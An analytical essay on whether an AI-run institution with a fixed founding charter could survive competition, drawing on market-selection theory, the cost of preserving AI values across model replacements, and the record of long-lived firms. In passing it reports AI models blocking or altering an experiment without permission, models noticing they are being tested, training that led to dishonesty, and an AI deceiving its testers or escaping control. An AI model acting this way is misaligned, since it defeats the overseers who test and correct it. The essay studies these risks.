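| Patient but mistaken | 0.99 | 60% | −0.030 |
| Less patient but accurate | 0.98 | 50% | −0.020 |
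| Patient and accurate | 0.99 | 50% | −0.010 |

The mistaken agent loses to the less patient one, and both lose to the third. If the agents have logarithmic utility, so that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, the patient but mistaken agent consumes 1% of its wealth each year and invests the rest, 60% on heads and 40% on tails. The less patient agent consumes 2% and splits its investment evenly. The mistaken agent's wealth relative to the less patient agent's rises by about 21% if the coin lands heads and falls by about 19% if it lands tails. After one head and one tail, its relative wealth is down about 2%.

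The gap between these two indices is about 0.01 a year, so the mistaken agent would typically decline about as fast as the charter state does at a growth gap of one percentage point. But there is roughly a one in six chance that, through luck, the mistaken agent would have a larger share after 340 tosses than it started with.

Patience can make up for small mistakes in an agent's beliefs. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 could put the chance of a fair coin landing heads at up to about 57% and still outlast an accurate but less patient rival with a factor of 0.98. This should favour a locked-in AI institution over human governments, because its leaders do not age or face elections, and its charter could give the next century as much weight as this one. It would have no such advantage over rivals whose AI systems were equally patient.

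The index does not depend on what agents want to buy. An agent that spends its income on temples and one that spends it on opera houses have the same chance of survival if they are equally patient and equally accurate. The theorem does require that an extra unit of consumption becomes extremely valuable to an agent that has almost nothing, but this is a standard assumption that most goals could meet. For the charter state, the theorem leads to the same conclusion as the strategy-stealing argument, but adds a proof and a list of conditions.

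### Fixed goals and frozen beliefs

The survival index also implies that a charter could ruin a state by fixing false beliefs, even if it leaves the state's tastes unchanged. Founders who want to preserve their values may also preserve their opinions about facts. A religious charter might include claims about history or medicine, and a political one might include a theory of how economies grow. If the AI systems have to act on a false claim, the state loses resources every year, like the agent that always bets too much on heads. A charter can avoid this problem by fixing only the state's goals and letting the AI systems learn everything else, though many creeds do not clearly separate values from facts.

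Being free to learn is not always enough to succeed against competitors. *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025) compares two kinds of learner in a model of an asset market. A Bayesian learner assigns probabilities to a set of hypotheses about the world and updates them as evidence comes in. A no-regret learner makes no assumptions about how the world works. It adjusts its investments according to past returns, and aims to do nearly as well as the best fixed strategy chosen in hindsight. Its regret is how far it has fallen short of that strategy so far.

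The Bayesian learner drives out the no-regret learner if the truth is among the Bayesian's hypotheses. An agent survives only if its regret stays within a constant amount of every competitor's, and the gap between the no-regret learner's regret and the Bayesian's keeps growing without limit. This can be very slow. If the gap grows as half the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, the no-regret learner's wealth relative to the Bayesian's falls to a tenth after 100 rounds, but to a hundredth only after 10,000.

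The result reverses if the Bayesian learner starts without the correct hypothesis. It will then almost surely vanish, however close its best hypothesis is to the truth. The same happens if it makes tiny random errors in weighing new evidence against old. A change in the world can also hurt a Bayesian learner that began with all the right hypotheses. After years of evidence against one of them, the learner gives that hypothesis a probability of almost zero. If the hypothesis then becomes true, the learner can take a very long time to recover.

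A charter state whose founders fixed its AI's beliefs about the world as well as its goals would risk both problems. Easley and colleagues offer two remedies, and the state could use either without changing its charter. The first is to keep the probability of every hypothesis high enough that the learner can return to it. The second is to follow the Bayesian strategy while simulating a no-regret learner alongside it, and to switch if the simulation does much better. The state could likewise simulate its rivals' methods and adopt them if its own fell behind.

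### Where the market theorem fails

The claim that preferences don't matter depends heavily on the assumption that resources are bounded. Blume and Easley warn that their conclusions may fail if total resources grow too quickly. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) analyses a growing economy, where an investor's survival also depends on risk aversion. Even slight differences in preferences can let an investor with persistently wrong beliefs dominate the market.

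The reason is easiest to see in a case with no uncertainty. In a growing economy, people expect to be richer later, so they have more reason to spend now if extra wealth quickly loses its value to them as they get richer. Suppose two agents both discount the future by 1% a year, in an economy growing at 3%. When an agent's spending doubles, the value it places on an extra unit of spending falls to a half for the first agent and a quarter for the second. If the first agent owns nearly everything, the interest rate settles at about 4%, and at that rate the second agent increases its spending by only 1.5% a year. Its share of total spending then falls tenfold about every 150 years, even though it is as patient as the first agent and makes no mistakes.

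A state whose charter would be nearly fulfilled by a certain number of temples resembles the second agent. It has little reason to save for a much richer future, since it would have little use for the money. A state has far more reason to save if its charter always calls for more temples and counts the thousandth as much as the first. Under the theorem, most tastes are therefore no handicap in a world of fixed resources, but in a growing one it matters how easily an institution is satisfied.

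Incomplete markets also weaken selection. A good forecaster takes money from a bad one by betting against it, which requires a market for the bet. *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets* (Coury and Sciubba, 2009) shows that when some bets are unavailable, an agent can survive even if it is both less patient than others and permanently wrong. For example, nobody can currently buy a security that pays out if a government's theory of history is false. The charter state might hold many such false beliefs for centuries without losing anything to better-informed rivals, as long as the beliefs did not affect what it built or bought.

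Selection can also be too slow to matter. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* finds that when all investors have the same preferences, those with wrong beliefs lose in the end, but in calibrations of the model this process is "excessively slow". A theorem about the long-run limit gives little reason to expect a state to decline within any particular century.

The most serious omission when these models are applied to states is force. Nobody in the models can seize an agent's income or prevent it from trading. A patient state that saved a great deal and spent little on its army might have the highest survival index and still lose everything to a neighbour. The models also leave out embargoes and theft of technology. The results therefore apply best to relative decline among states that leave each other alone, and are of very little use for understanding conquest.

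### Rivals that want only to expand

The arguments so far concern institutions that want resources for some further purpose, but a rival might want growth for its own sake. In discussions of space colonization, people sometimes call such value systems locusts, because they consume whatever they reach in order to reach more. Suppose a civilization could travel 1% faster by burning up every star system it passed through. A civilization that wanted to live in those systems could match this speed only by destroying what it was competing for, while a locust civilization would lose nothing it valued.

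Bargaining cannot solve this problem as it could with an ordinary competitor. Two civilizations that wanted to use the stars would both gain from agreeing to travel more slowly and burn less. A locust, which values expansion itself, would have no reason to agree. The same is true of an arms race in which one side builds weapons reluctantly and the other likes having them.

It is unclear how much of an advantage locusts, institutions that use their wealth only to acquire more, would have. They would gain little if burning a star system barely increases the speed of travel, or if the first to arrive can easily defend what they hold. The comparison also assumes the worst possible opponent from all conceivable value systems. Someone would have to build a locust or turn into one, and few founders would want to create such an institution.

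Rivals could still drift toward valuing growth for its own sake without anyone intending it. A firm may at first seek growth in order to serve its customers, then gradually come to treat growth as the purpose of the business. Among rivals that can change their values, those that make this change will tend to grow faster, and their share of the world will rise. The charter state can't make the change, so it might start out among rivals whose goals divert as many resources from growth as its own do, and after several centuries face only rivals whose goals divert fewer.

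### Whether values and competition come apart

These examples reflect a broader disagreement about whether competition will continue to shape values. It has until now. People care about status, their children and their own survival partly because ancestors who cared about these things left more descendants. If AI systems can use the same methods whatever their goals, competition would select only among the methods. The share of power behind each goal would then stay roughly what it was when such systems took over.

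Some argue that fixed values are a handicap because agents have to create successors, or at least updated versions of themselves. An agent that would accept any powerful successor has an easier task than one that insists on a successor with exactly its own goals, because the second agent also has to check the successor's goals, which could take a little effort or a lot. More generally, an intelligent system could have almost any goal, but some goals may be harder to pursue or preserve than others.

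Values that change too easily can also be a handicap. An agent that doesn't care what its successors want will soon have successors that want something else, and their success will do nothing for its own goals. Competition might therefore favour moderately stable values, though the best amount of stability would probably vary with the circumstances. When there is plenty of unclaimed territory or a new technology to exploit, an agent that moves quickly and does little to check its successors may gain the most. Once others have claimed everything, speed matters less and it may be better to keep successors loyal.

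Even if the charter state's values had no effect on its ability to compete, it could still lose a war or adopt a bad strategy, as any state could. But there would be no particular reason to expect the charter to cause its decline. If its values did have some effect, much would depend on what the charter requires.

### What different charters would cost

Fixed goals handicap a state least when they concern what it eventually does with its wealth. A charter that calls for temples in distant galaxies, or a monument after the world economy has stopped growing, requires almost nothing today beyond storing the instruction. Such a state could behave like its most ambitious rival for centuries. It would mainly need to keep its goals intact and avoid becoming satisfied too early.

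A charter that requires spending every year is more expensive. If machines do all the work, output depends largely on how many machines a state has built, so growth should be roughly proportional to the share of output it reinvests. Suppose that reinvesting 30% of output gives growth of 3% a year. If religious observances take 5% of the charter state's output, and the money comes out of investment, the state grows at 2.5%. If its rivals grow at 3%, its share of total output would fall from 25% to 1% in about 700 years.

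The rivals also consume some of their output, however. If their citizens insist on consuming 70% of it, they can reinvest only 30%. A charter state with few human residents and modest ceremonies might consume 50% and reinvest the other half. By the same rule, it would grow at 5%, and its share would rise from 25% to 75% in about 110 years. Fixed values would be no handicap here, because the rivals' freely chosen values require more consumption. The rivals could consume less, but only if their citizens agreed.

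The competitive disadvantage is hardest to estimate for prohibitions. A charter might forbid lying, weapons that choose their own targets, or any change to human genes. Such a rule is no handicap until somebody finds an important use for the forbidden method, and it may even bring benefits. In Andon Labs' tests, GPT-6 Astra was honest with suppliers and still earned more than GPT-6 Sol, though the two models differ in other ways. A state that cannot lie might also find it easier to make agreements.

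But a prohibition can suddenly become a much greater handicap. Japan's rulers could do without guns until a fleet arrived that had them. The charter state can at least estimate how fast an annual expense will make it decline, and try to save elsewhere. It can't make that estimate for a prohibition, because the effect depends on inventions that the founders could not foresee. A rule that had been harmless could cause a defeat if a rival developed one decisive weapon.

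Founders could try to limit this danger by allowing exceptions when the state's survival is at stake. They would then have to decide who may declare an emergency, and how to stop the AI systems from declaring one whenever a rule was inconvenient. Even an honest system might find that its rivals were always close to overtaking it. The emergency would then never end, and the state would survive without ever obeying the prohibition.

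## What it costs to keep values fixed while AI improves

Preserving a charter may take a lot of resources even if obeying it takes few, because the charter state's AI systems have to keep learning and their values could drift as they do. Besides resets, Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* suggests having copies supervise one another or take majority votes, refusing to consider certain arguments, or halting research altogether. Given these options, the paper judges it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to.

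A dominant institution can be as slow and wasteful as it likes in keeping its values fixed while AI improves. The charter state has rivals, so every safeguard uses resources it could have spent on keeping up with them.

### Resets, supervision and votes

An unaltered copy of the original AI has no information about what has happened since the founders made it, so the state has to brief it before every ruling. Forethought suggests briefing several copies in different ways and having them debate, so that the briefing doesn't decide the result. If such rulings are rare, this takes only a small share of the state's AI labor. Suppose the state refers 10,000 cases a year, and ten copies each do the equivalent of a thousand hours of work on every case. The total is 100 million hours a year, or the work of about 50,000 full-time workers, in a state that might run many millions of AI workers.

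The delay is a more serious problem, because an air-defence system has seconds to act and the briefing gets longer as the world changes. The paper's solution is to train task-specific AI systems to do what the slower process would recommend, and to test them on the most common situations. But a war against an inventive rival would produce many situations that nobody had tested.

Routine resets also erase what an AI has learned. The state could reset an AI clerk every evening and lose little, but an AI diplomat or engineer may be useful mainly because of several years of experience.

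A reset may not even restore the old behaviour if the software around the model has changed. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested a fixed version of a hosted model in June and again in August, found that some of its answers had changed, and concluded that "pinned weights are not pinned behavior". But *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found no significant change in the shopping choices of Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 over about two months, though those of Gemini 2.5 Flash did change. The charter state could largely avoid the problem by running its own hardware and keeping the old software.

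For work that needs a lot of context, the alternative to resets is supervision. One AI might spend months on a research problem while copies that spend much less time on it approve every new insight or design. Even if supervision took 5% of the state's output, all of it diverted from investment, it would be no worse than the religious observances in the earlier example, which took about 700 years to reduce the state's share to 1%. The state may lose more from good ideas that the supervisors reject. They know less than the researcher by design, and the most original discoveries may look the most suspicious to them.

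Majority votes remove only the errors that copies make independently. Suppose each copy misjudges 1% of cases, including 0.8% in which a misleading argument would persuade every copy. A vote among five copies then reduces the error rate from 1% to 0.8% but takes five times the computation. Copies with more varied experience would share fewer errors, but they would still have the same original training.

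It is unclear how much drift these safeguards would have to remove. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), simulated people with assigned values talked to one another. By the stricter of two measures, 1.9% of those played by GPT-4o drifted from their values. That is encouraging, but a conversation is a much milder test than years of running a ministry.

### Refusing arguments and halting research

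Forethought suggests that if some argument keeps unsettling the AI systems, the institution could build weak AI systems to recognize it and keep it away from the others. When a decision depended on the argument, the institution would pick an option that was safe but not the best. Anthropic already does something similar for a different purpose. According to its *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 passes queries on some dangerous topics to a weaker model. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and some of those queries are harmless.

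A filter like that would do the charter state little harm if it blocked only theology. It would do far more harm if it blocked research into how AI systems acquire goals, because the state needs that research to build loyal successors. Rivals could also exploit the filter. Unlike a dominant institution, the charter state could not stop everyone else from investigating a troublesome idea, and a neighbour might attach the idea to every trade offer it made.

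The surest way for an institution to keep its values fixed is to stop developing. The paper expresses especially high confidence that a civilization on Earth could stay stable for millions of years, because such stability is compatible with complete stagnation. An AI that never faced a new kind of problem would have to learn very little.

Of all the safeguards, this one most weakens the charter state against its rivals. If a halt ended the state's growth while its rivals grew at 3% a year, its share of world output would fall from 25% to 1% in about 120 years. If the rivals grew at 30%, the same fall would take about 13 years. The state might grow for a while by building more of the machines it already had, but its weapons would still become obsolete. It would also give up AI's help with research. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites an estimate by METR, which evaluates AI systems,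 that AI is speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9.

The state could instead stop its own research and copy its rivals' inventions a few years later, which would lower its share only once. But the most valuable of those inventions would probably be better AI.

### The replacement problem

An institution with rivals has to adopt better AI and carry its goals into each new system. This difficulty largely doesn't arise in Forethought's argument, because a dominant institution can forbid any AI better than its own. The paper also suggests that founders might accept an AI that only mostly shared their values, because there would be no more imperfect handovers after that, whereas every human generation has to make one. An institution with rivals has to keep making them, perhaps much more often than human generations do.

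*Both Columns, One Vendor* (Maier, 2026) gives the release dates of four recent Claude models: Opus 4.7 on 16 April 2026, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The releases were 53 days apart on average. At that pace, an institution that adopted every new model would replace its model 100 times in less than fifteen years.

If each replacement has a 1% chance of altering the goals, the chance that they survive 100 replacements is about 37% (0.99^100). To have a 50% chance of keeping its goals for a thousand years at the present pace of replacement, the institution would need to reduce the risk to about one in 10,000 per replacement.

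This calculation assumes that the risk is always the same, that the replacements are independent, and that nobody repairs an alteration. The result changes a great deal without these assumptions.

| Risk that a replacement alters the goals | Chance of keeping them through 100 replacements |
|---|---|
| 1% each time, independently | 37% |
| 1% at first, falling by a twentieth of itself each time | 82% |
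| 1% at first, rising by a hundredth of itself each time | 18% |
| 2% each time for half of institutions, none for the rest | 57% |
| 1% each time, but the institution reverses nine in ten alterations | 90% |

Independence is probably the least realistic of the three. An institution tends to use similar methods each time, so a method that worked for the last replacement is more likely to work for the next. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) relies on this kind of reasoning when it cites experience with earlier models as evidence that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. In the table's example with two kinds of institution, the average risk at the first replacement is still 1%, but more institutions keep their goals because the failures are concentrated in half of them. An institution that kept its goals through 50 replacements could raise its confidence that it was the safe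 kind from 50% to 73%.

But a good record is weaker evidence about systems that are very different from earlier ones. A method might work for a hundred replacements and then fail once a new AI is clever enough to deceive its testers. The new AI may also think in different concepts. If the charter requires "reverence" and the new system has no exact equivalent, its makers have to decide what the word now means.

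Correction could help more than anything else in the table, provided that an unaltered system still has the power to intervene. The state could leave its old AI in charge for six months while it watched the new one. By the earlier reasoning about delays, this would reduce the state's share from 25% to just under 25% in a world growing at 3% a year, and to about 23% in one growing at 30%. That loss seems tolerable in peacetime, but in a war the state would be fighting with AI about three versions behind the enemy's.

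Small changes are harder to catch. If each replacement moves the goals one unit in a random direction, they will typically end up about ten units from where they started after 100 replacements. If the changes all go the same way, they will end up 100 units away. A system that compares its successor only with itself might approve every step. Comparing each new system with the original would prevent this, but the original may be unable to understand a system a hundred versions more advanced. Forethought suggests making each new system only slightly stronger than its testers, and using several testers with more computing time.

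That advice makes it hard to save money by replacing AI less often. If the charter state upgraded every five years, 100 replacements would take five centuries. But each new system would be much stronger than the one checking it, and the state would be five years behind shortly before each upgrade. With growth at 30%, as in the earlier example, the state would temporarily lose about two thirds of its share because of that delay.

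### How much behaviour changes between versions

Nobody has measured how likely an AI's final goals are to change when it is replaced, but developers publish comparisons of how successive models behave. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model was more honest about its own work and less reckless than Opus 4.7, but in several settings was easier to mislead with malicious instructions hidden in what it read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that in long conversations the model handled requests about biological weapons better than Opus 5 did, but handled requests about surveillance and influence operations worse.

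Some of the differences between model versions are large. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models in a fictional laboratory where an experiment raised ethical objections. In 8 of 20 runs, Claude Opus 4.5 blocked or altered the experiment without permission but told the team. Opus 4.6 did so in 13 runs, Opus 4.7 in 2 and Opus 4.8 in 5. The researchers warn that 20 runs are too few to rank the models, and they developed the scenario partly by testing it on Opus 4.5. Still, the drop from 13 to 2 is unlikely to be chance.

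OpenAI's models have changed too. *DelusionEval* (2026) measured how chatbots respond in conversations with people who may be delusional. GPT-4.1 discouraged violence in 5.7% of the relevant cases and GPT-5.4 in 51%. For self-harm, the figures were 20.3% and 70%. Behaviour can also change under the same model name. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 about two months after another group had and found that its balance of good and bad behaviour had completely reversed, while ChatGPT-4o behaved much as before.

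This evidence does not show that final goals change at every replacement. Developers wanted many of these differences, and a model can behave differently because it is more capable or better informed. None of the companies was trying to keep every value fixed, whereas the charter state would be. Models may also become more consistent as they get larger. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 did at least as well as its strongest earlier model on all 15 measures of adherence to the company's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave.

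But some changes were accidental. Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile AI agents, and later found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. An attempt to make the AI better at business would therefore have undermined a charter that forbade lying. A 1% risk per replacement looks optimistic for a detailed charter under present methods. The risk might be lower for a charter with one broad requirement.

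A state would want smaller, cheaper models for routine jobs, and making them creates more handovers from one model to another. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which compared 32 models, warns that distillation and later training may systematically weaken safety.

Tests can also miss changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) altered two small models by training them on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. One of them, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, its answers looked the same as those of a model trained only on good advice until the harmful share reached 90%. With reasoning off, the same model's answers got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. In an earlier trial, an overall score for seven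 kinds of behaviour stayed the same even though some individual scores changed. A state that tested its new AI only in the normal setting, with reasoning on, or looked only at the overall score could approve a system that had already changed.

### What safety training costs

Researchers use "alignment tax" or "safety tax" for the capability that a model loses when its developers train it to behave well. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as:

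alignment tax = capability score before safety training − capability score after it

The alignment tax varies widely. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) found that moving from a weak to a strong alignment setting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a school mathematics test from 82.2 to 65.5, but lowered Llama 3.1-8B's only from 57.0 to 54.7. Both models became more truthful. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) cites an experiment in which general ability fell further as safety improved, and defines the tax as something that "inevitably" follows from safety training.

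That definition is too strong. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) advises measuring safety and usefulness together rather than assuming a loss. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding examples of well-behaved AI to a model's initial training data had only a marginal effect on capability. Other researchers have reduced the tax by using shorter examples of safe reasoning, or by leaving unchanged the parts of the model that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026).

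Opus 4.8 is a more practical example of the tax. After Anthropic removed the business training that had encouraged dishonesty, the new model no longer showed the same misconduct in the vending-machine simulation. It also made less money, because swindlers fooled it more easily and it negotiated worse deals. The company said it was working on training that would improve both conduct and business performance. Four months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) announced a model that had the best results so far on its main alignment test and cost 40% less to run than Opus 5. So a developer can improve behaviour and capability together, but this doesn't show that the tax was zero, because a rival with the same technology and no such scruples might have built an even better model.

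If fixed values left the charter state's AI a constant six months behind its rivals', the lag would matter little. But AI increasingly does the research that produces better AI, so a weaker model could slow all of the state's later progress. Suppose this reduces the state's growth rate by a fiftieth, from 3% to 2.94%, while its rivals grow at 3%. Its share would then take about 6,000 years to fall from 25% to 1%. If rivals grew at 30% and the state at 29.4%, the same fall would take about 750 years. A slowdown of this size would matter to an institution meant to last a million years, but hardly to one meant to last a century.

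### Cheaper checks and careless rivals

AI may reduce the cost of checking as fast as it increases the need for it. Before releasing Opus 4.8, Anthropic had other Claude models conduct about 2,600 test sessions and review several hundred thousand records from Opus 4.8's training. Human staff could hardly have read so much. Anthropic was competing with other leading AI developers at the time, so an institution with rivals can afford at least this much checking.

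The charter state would also have full access to its own models, which outside testers usually lack. In Kaplan's experiment, measurements of Qwen's internal activity showed the effect of the harmful training even when its answers did not. If such tools improve as AI does, the risk from each replacement might fall quickly enough to match the more hopeful rows of the table.

However, better AI is also better at recognizing tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that awareness of being tested affected a substantive choice in 43% of the audit sessions with Claude Mythos 5.2, 36% with Opus 5.5 and 32% with Opus 5. A model that notices a test may still behave as it would elsewhere, but the tester can be less sure of this. Forethought's account of testing relies on testers being at least as competent as the AI they examine, and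 an institution can arrange this most easily if it never improves its AI.

Rivals that skip the checks would also face dangers, since even a developer that tests heavily can become less sure of its control. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low", up from "very low", after incidents involving its models in cybersecurity tests.

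Suppose careless states grow at 3.5% a year and careful ones at 3%, but each careless state has a 1% chance every year of losing control of its AI and collapsing. After a century, about 37% of the careless states would remain. Each survivor would have about 1.6 times the output of a careful state that started at the same size, but together the survivors would produce only about 60% as much as a group of careful states that started with the same total output. The careful group ends up larger in this example because the yearly risk of collapse is greater than the extra growth from carelessness.

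The charter state could still lose to a careless rival that attacked before losing control of its AI systems. Even after the rival's government lost control, those systems might keep running its factories and army in pursuit of goals that nobody had chosen. The charter state would then face a competitor with no human population to feed.

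## What the record of firms shows

No locked-in AI institution exists yet, so the growth rates and risks in these examples are guesses. Firms provide some real evidence, because many change slowly and a few still serve a purpose that a founder fixed generations ago. If markets reliably removed such firms, that would support the view that rivals would outcompete the charter state.

### How long companies last

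Daepp, Hamilton and colleagues (2015), in *The mortality of companies*, followed 26,561 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. They counted a company as born when it first reported sales in a stock-market database and as dead when it stopped reporting them. Half of a typical group of companies had died after about ten years, with estimates ranging from 7 to 12 years depending on the method.

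A company's risk of disappearing hardly depended on its age, so one that had been on the market for 30 years was about as likely to disappear in the next year as one that had been there for ten. British companies disappeared at a similar rate. Of 1,513 companies in 1948, only 19 survived the next 70 years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *Corporate Darwinism* (2021). A half-life of ten years would have left about 12.

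The pattern differs when researchers follow companies from their founding. *On the Mortality of Companies* (2022) tracks groups of more than 500,000 start-ups this way and finds that their yearly mortality risk falls for the first 20 to 30 years, then starts to rise.

A constant risk also fails to explain the oldest companies. Daepp and colleagues calculate that if the world had 100 million companies and each faced a risk of about 10% a year, some 4,500 would last 100 years and none would last 200. Yet several companies in Japan and Europe have lasted for centuries. Kongo Gumi, a Japanese temple builder, operated from 578 until it went into liquidation in 2006. A few companies evidently face a much lower risk than the rest, and a locked-in AI institution would presumably try to be one of them.

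Most of the companies that disappeared had not gone bust. Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 45.1% of the exits, bankruptcy for 4.5% and liquidation for 3.5%. The others mostly left the stock market or stopped reporting for unspecified reasons. The next table shows how long companies would last if only some kinds of exit were possible, starting from a half-life of ten years.

| Exits that can happen | Half-life | Chance of lasting 40 years | Chance of lasting 100 years |
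|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10 years | 6% | 0.1% |
| All except mergers and acquisitions | 18 years | 22% | 2% |
| Only bankruptcy and liquidation | 125 years | 80% | 57% |

The last row is too optimistic. Some companies sell themselves because they are about to fail, and some of the unexplained exits were probably failures too. But the range is so wide that we can learn little from the ten-year figure alone about how often competition destroys a company.

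A merger also affects a locked-in institution differently from an ordinary one, because the buyer can discard the old firm's purpose, which is the only thing a charter exists to protect. This can happen even if the products and most of the staff carry on and the shareholders are happy with the sale. An AI firm with a fixed charter would therefore have more reason than most to refuse an offer, and if it had no outside shareholders, nobody could accept the offer on its behalf.

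### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

In *What Determines Productivity?* (2011), a review of research, the economist Chad Syverson reports that within a narrowly defined American manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity typically produces almost twice as much as one at the 10th from the same measured labour, capital and materials. Some of this gap may come from measurement errors or price differences. Less productive plants are more likely to close, but many stay open for years.

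The losses in the earlier examples look small by comparison. An otherwise excellent firm that lost 5% of its output because of a charter would still be far more productive than many of its competitors.

However, ordinary inefficiency tends to fade. In the studies Syverson reviewed, plants kept roughly 60% to 80% of their advantage or disadvantage from one year to the next. At those rates, 8% to 33% would remain after five years. A badly run plant may get a new manager or copy a neighbour, whereas the handicap from a charter would stay the same every year. A market where firms survive a temporary handicap of 20% might still wear down a firm with a permanent one of 5%.

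Selection is also stronger when customers can switch easily. Syverson showed this in an earlier study of ready-mixed concrete, which hardens too quickly to travel far. Where there was a lot of construction in a small area, builders could choose among several plants. Average productivity was higher in those places and the gaps between plants were smaller, apparently because plants there had to be much more efficient to survive than isolated plants did.

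In *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries* (2007), Nicholas Bloom and John Van Reenen scored 732 medium-sized manufacturers in the United States, Britain, France and Germany on 18 management practices, such as how they set targets and whether they promoted people on merit. Firms with higher scores were more productive and more likely to survive. But there was a long tail of very badly managed firms, and these were more common where competition was weak.

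Bad management was also more common in family firms that passed control to the eldest son. The eldest son is seldom the best manager available, yet this fixed rule has survived in many firms, helped by weak competition. The charter state might be in a similar position, because its residents can't change governments as easily as a builder changes concrete suppliers.

### Whether old organizations rot

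*Will World Government Rot?* extends Hanson's earlier remarks about software. As programmers add features and adapt a program to new machines, usually haphazardly, parts that were once separate come to depend on each other, and each further change takes more work. A thorough reorganization can restore some flexibility for a while, but people almost always end up discarding a large program and writing a new one.

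Hanson thinks legal systems, firms and empires decay in much the same way, and he cites evidence that older firms grow more slowly. Industries keep innovating because new firms replace old ones, and they innovate far less when a few firms dominate. If this is right, the charter state would become steadily less able to copy its rivals' methods, even if it followed its charter and had enough money for research.

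The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman came close to the opposite view in *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change* (1984), arguing that selection tends to favour inert organizations, meaning those that change more slowly than their surroundings. They reasoned that customers, investors and staff prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for what they have done. To do this, an organization must reproduce the same roles and procedures day after day, and whatever makes its structure easy to reproduce also makes it hard to change.

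Hannan and Freeman expected an organization's core to be the part most resistant to change. They ranked its stated goals first in the core, followed by its form of authority, its main technology and its marketing. An old organization that changed its core would lose its settled routines and relationships, and for a time it would face the higher risk of failure that new organizations face.

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested this idea in *Resetting the Clock* (1993), using the histories of 1,011 Finnish newspapers from 1771 to 1963. A newspaper's risk of failure rose immediately after a major change and then declined. Change tended to be more dangerous for older newspapers. Newspapers in trouble may be more likely to change, however, in which case the trouble would explain both the change and the failure. Even so, the result counts against the assumption that a rival gains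 simply by being free to change. It may change at the wrong time or in the wrong direction, and suffer the disruption either way.

A firm's risk of death should rise with age if rot kills firms, and fall if reliability protects them. Daepp and colleagues found that the average risk stays constant, but a constant average can conceal changes in individual firms. Suppose half of all new firms have a 15% risk of death each year and the other half 5%. The weaker half die faster, so after ten years the average risk among the survivors is about 7.5%, down from 10%, although no firm has become safer. For the average to stay at 10%, the surviving firms' own risks would have to rise over the decade. The flat death rate is therefore compatible with a moderate amount of rot.

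Slower growth is harder to interpret. An old firm may grow slowly because it has decayed, or because it already sells to nearly everyone who wants its product. In either case, it declines relative to faster-growing firms without being any more likely to die.

### Companies with a founder's charter

The closest human parallel to a locked-in AI firm is probably a company that belongs to a foundation. The founder gives a controlling share to a foundation whose charter states a purpose, often to keep the company going and give some of its profits to charity or science. The foundation has no owners, and its board must follow the charter. Denmark has many such companies, including the brewer Carlsberg, the drug company Novo Nordisk and the shipping company Maersk.

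Carlsberg is an example of how such a purpose can work in a competitive market. Its founder, J. C. Jacobsen, set up the Carlsberg Foundation in 1876 to support science and later left it his brewery. He instructed his successors to perfect the art of brewing regardless of immediate profit. The company has competed with ordinary brewers ever since.

*Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (2018), by Steen Thomsen, Thomas Poulsen, Christa Børsting and Johan Kuhn, found that Danish companies owned by foundations had about a 60% chance of surviving for 40 years, compared with about 10% for other companies. The foundation-owned companies also borrowed less and replaced their managers less often. In earlier research, Thomsen and Caspar Rose found that foundation-owned companies on the Copenhagen stock exchange performed no worse than others, although no owner was pressing them for profits.

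This is the best evidence that a fixed purpose need not ruin a company, but some of the difference in survival has other causes. Founders are more likely to create a foundation for a company that is already successful. A foundation can also refuse to sell the company, which protects it from takeovers. In the table above, removing mergers and acquisitions raises the chance of lasting 40 years from 6% to 22%, so this protection could explain part of the Danish gap, though probably not all of it. A company that survives may also still be losing market share.

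These charters are also less rigid than the charter state's would be. For a long time, the Carlsberg Foundation had to own at least 51% of the brewery's shares. This made it harder for the company to compete, because it limited how much money the company could raise by issuing new shares. In 2007 the foundation changed its charter so that it needed only a quarter of the capital, as long as it kept 51% of the votes. Its purpose stayed the same, and it kept control of the company. The next year Carlsberg and Heineken bought the British brewer Scottish & Newcastle.

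### How competition changed AI developers' promises

AI developers have faced similar pressure over their safety promises. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises not to release a model capable enough to contribute to severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, without sufficient safeguards. At the highest level of danger, "Critical", it also promises to halt development until it has specified what safeguards would be enough.

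The framework lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm what the rival did. It must also judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

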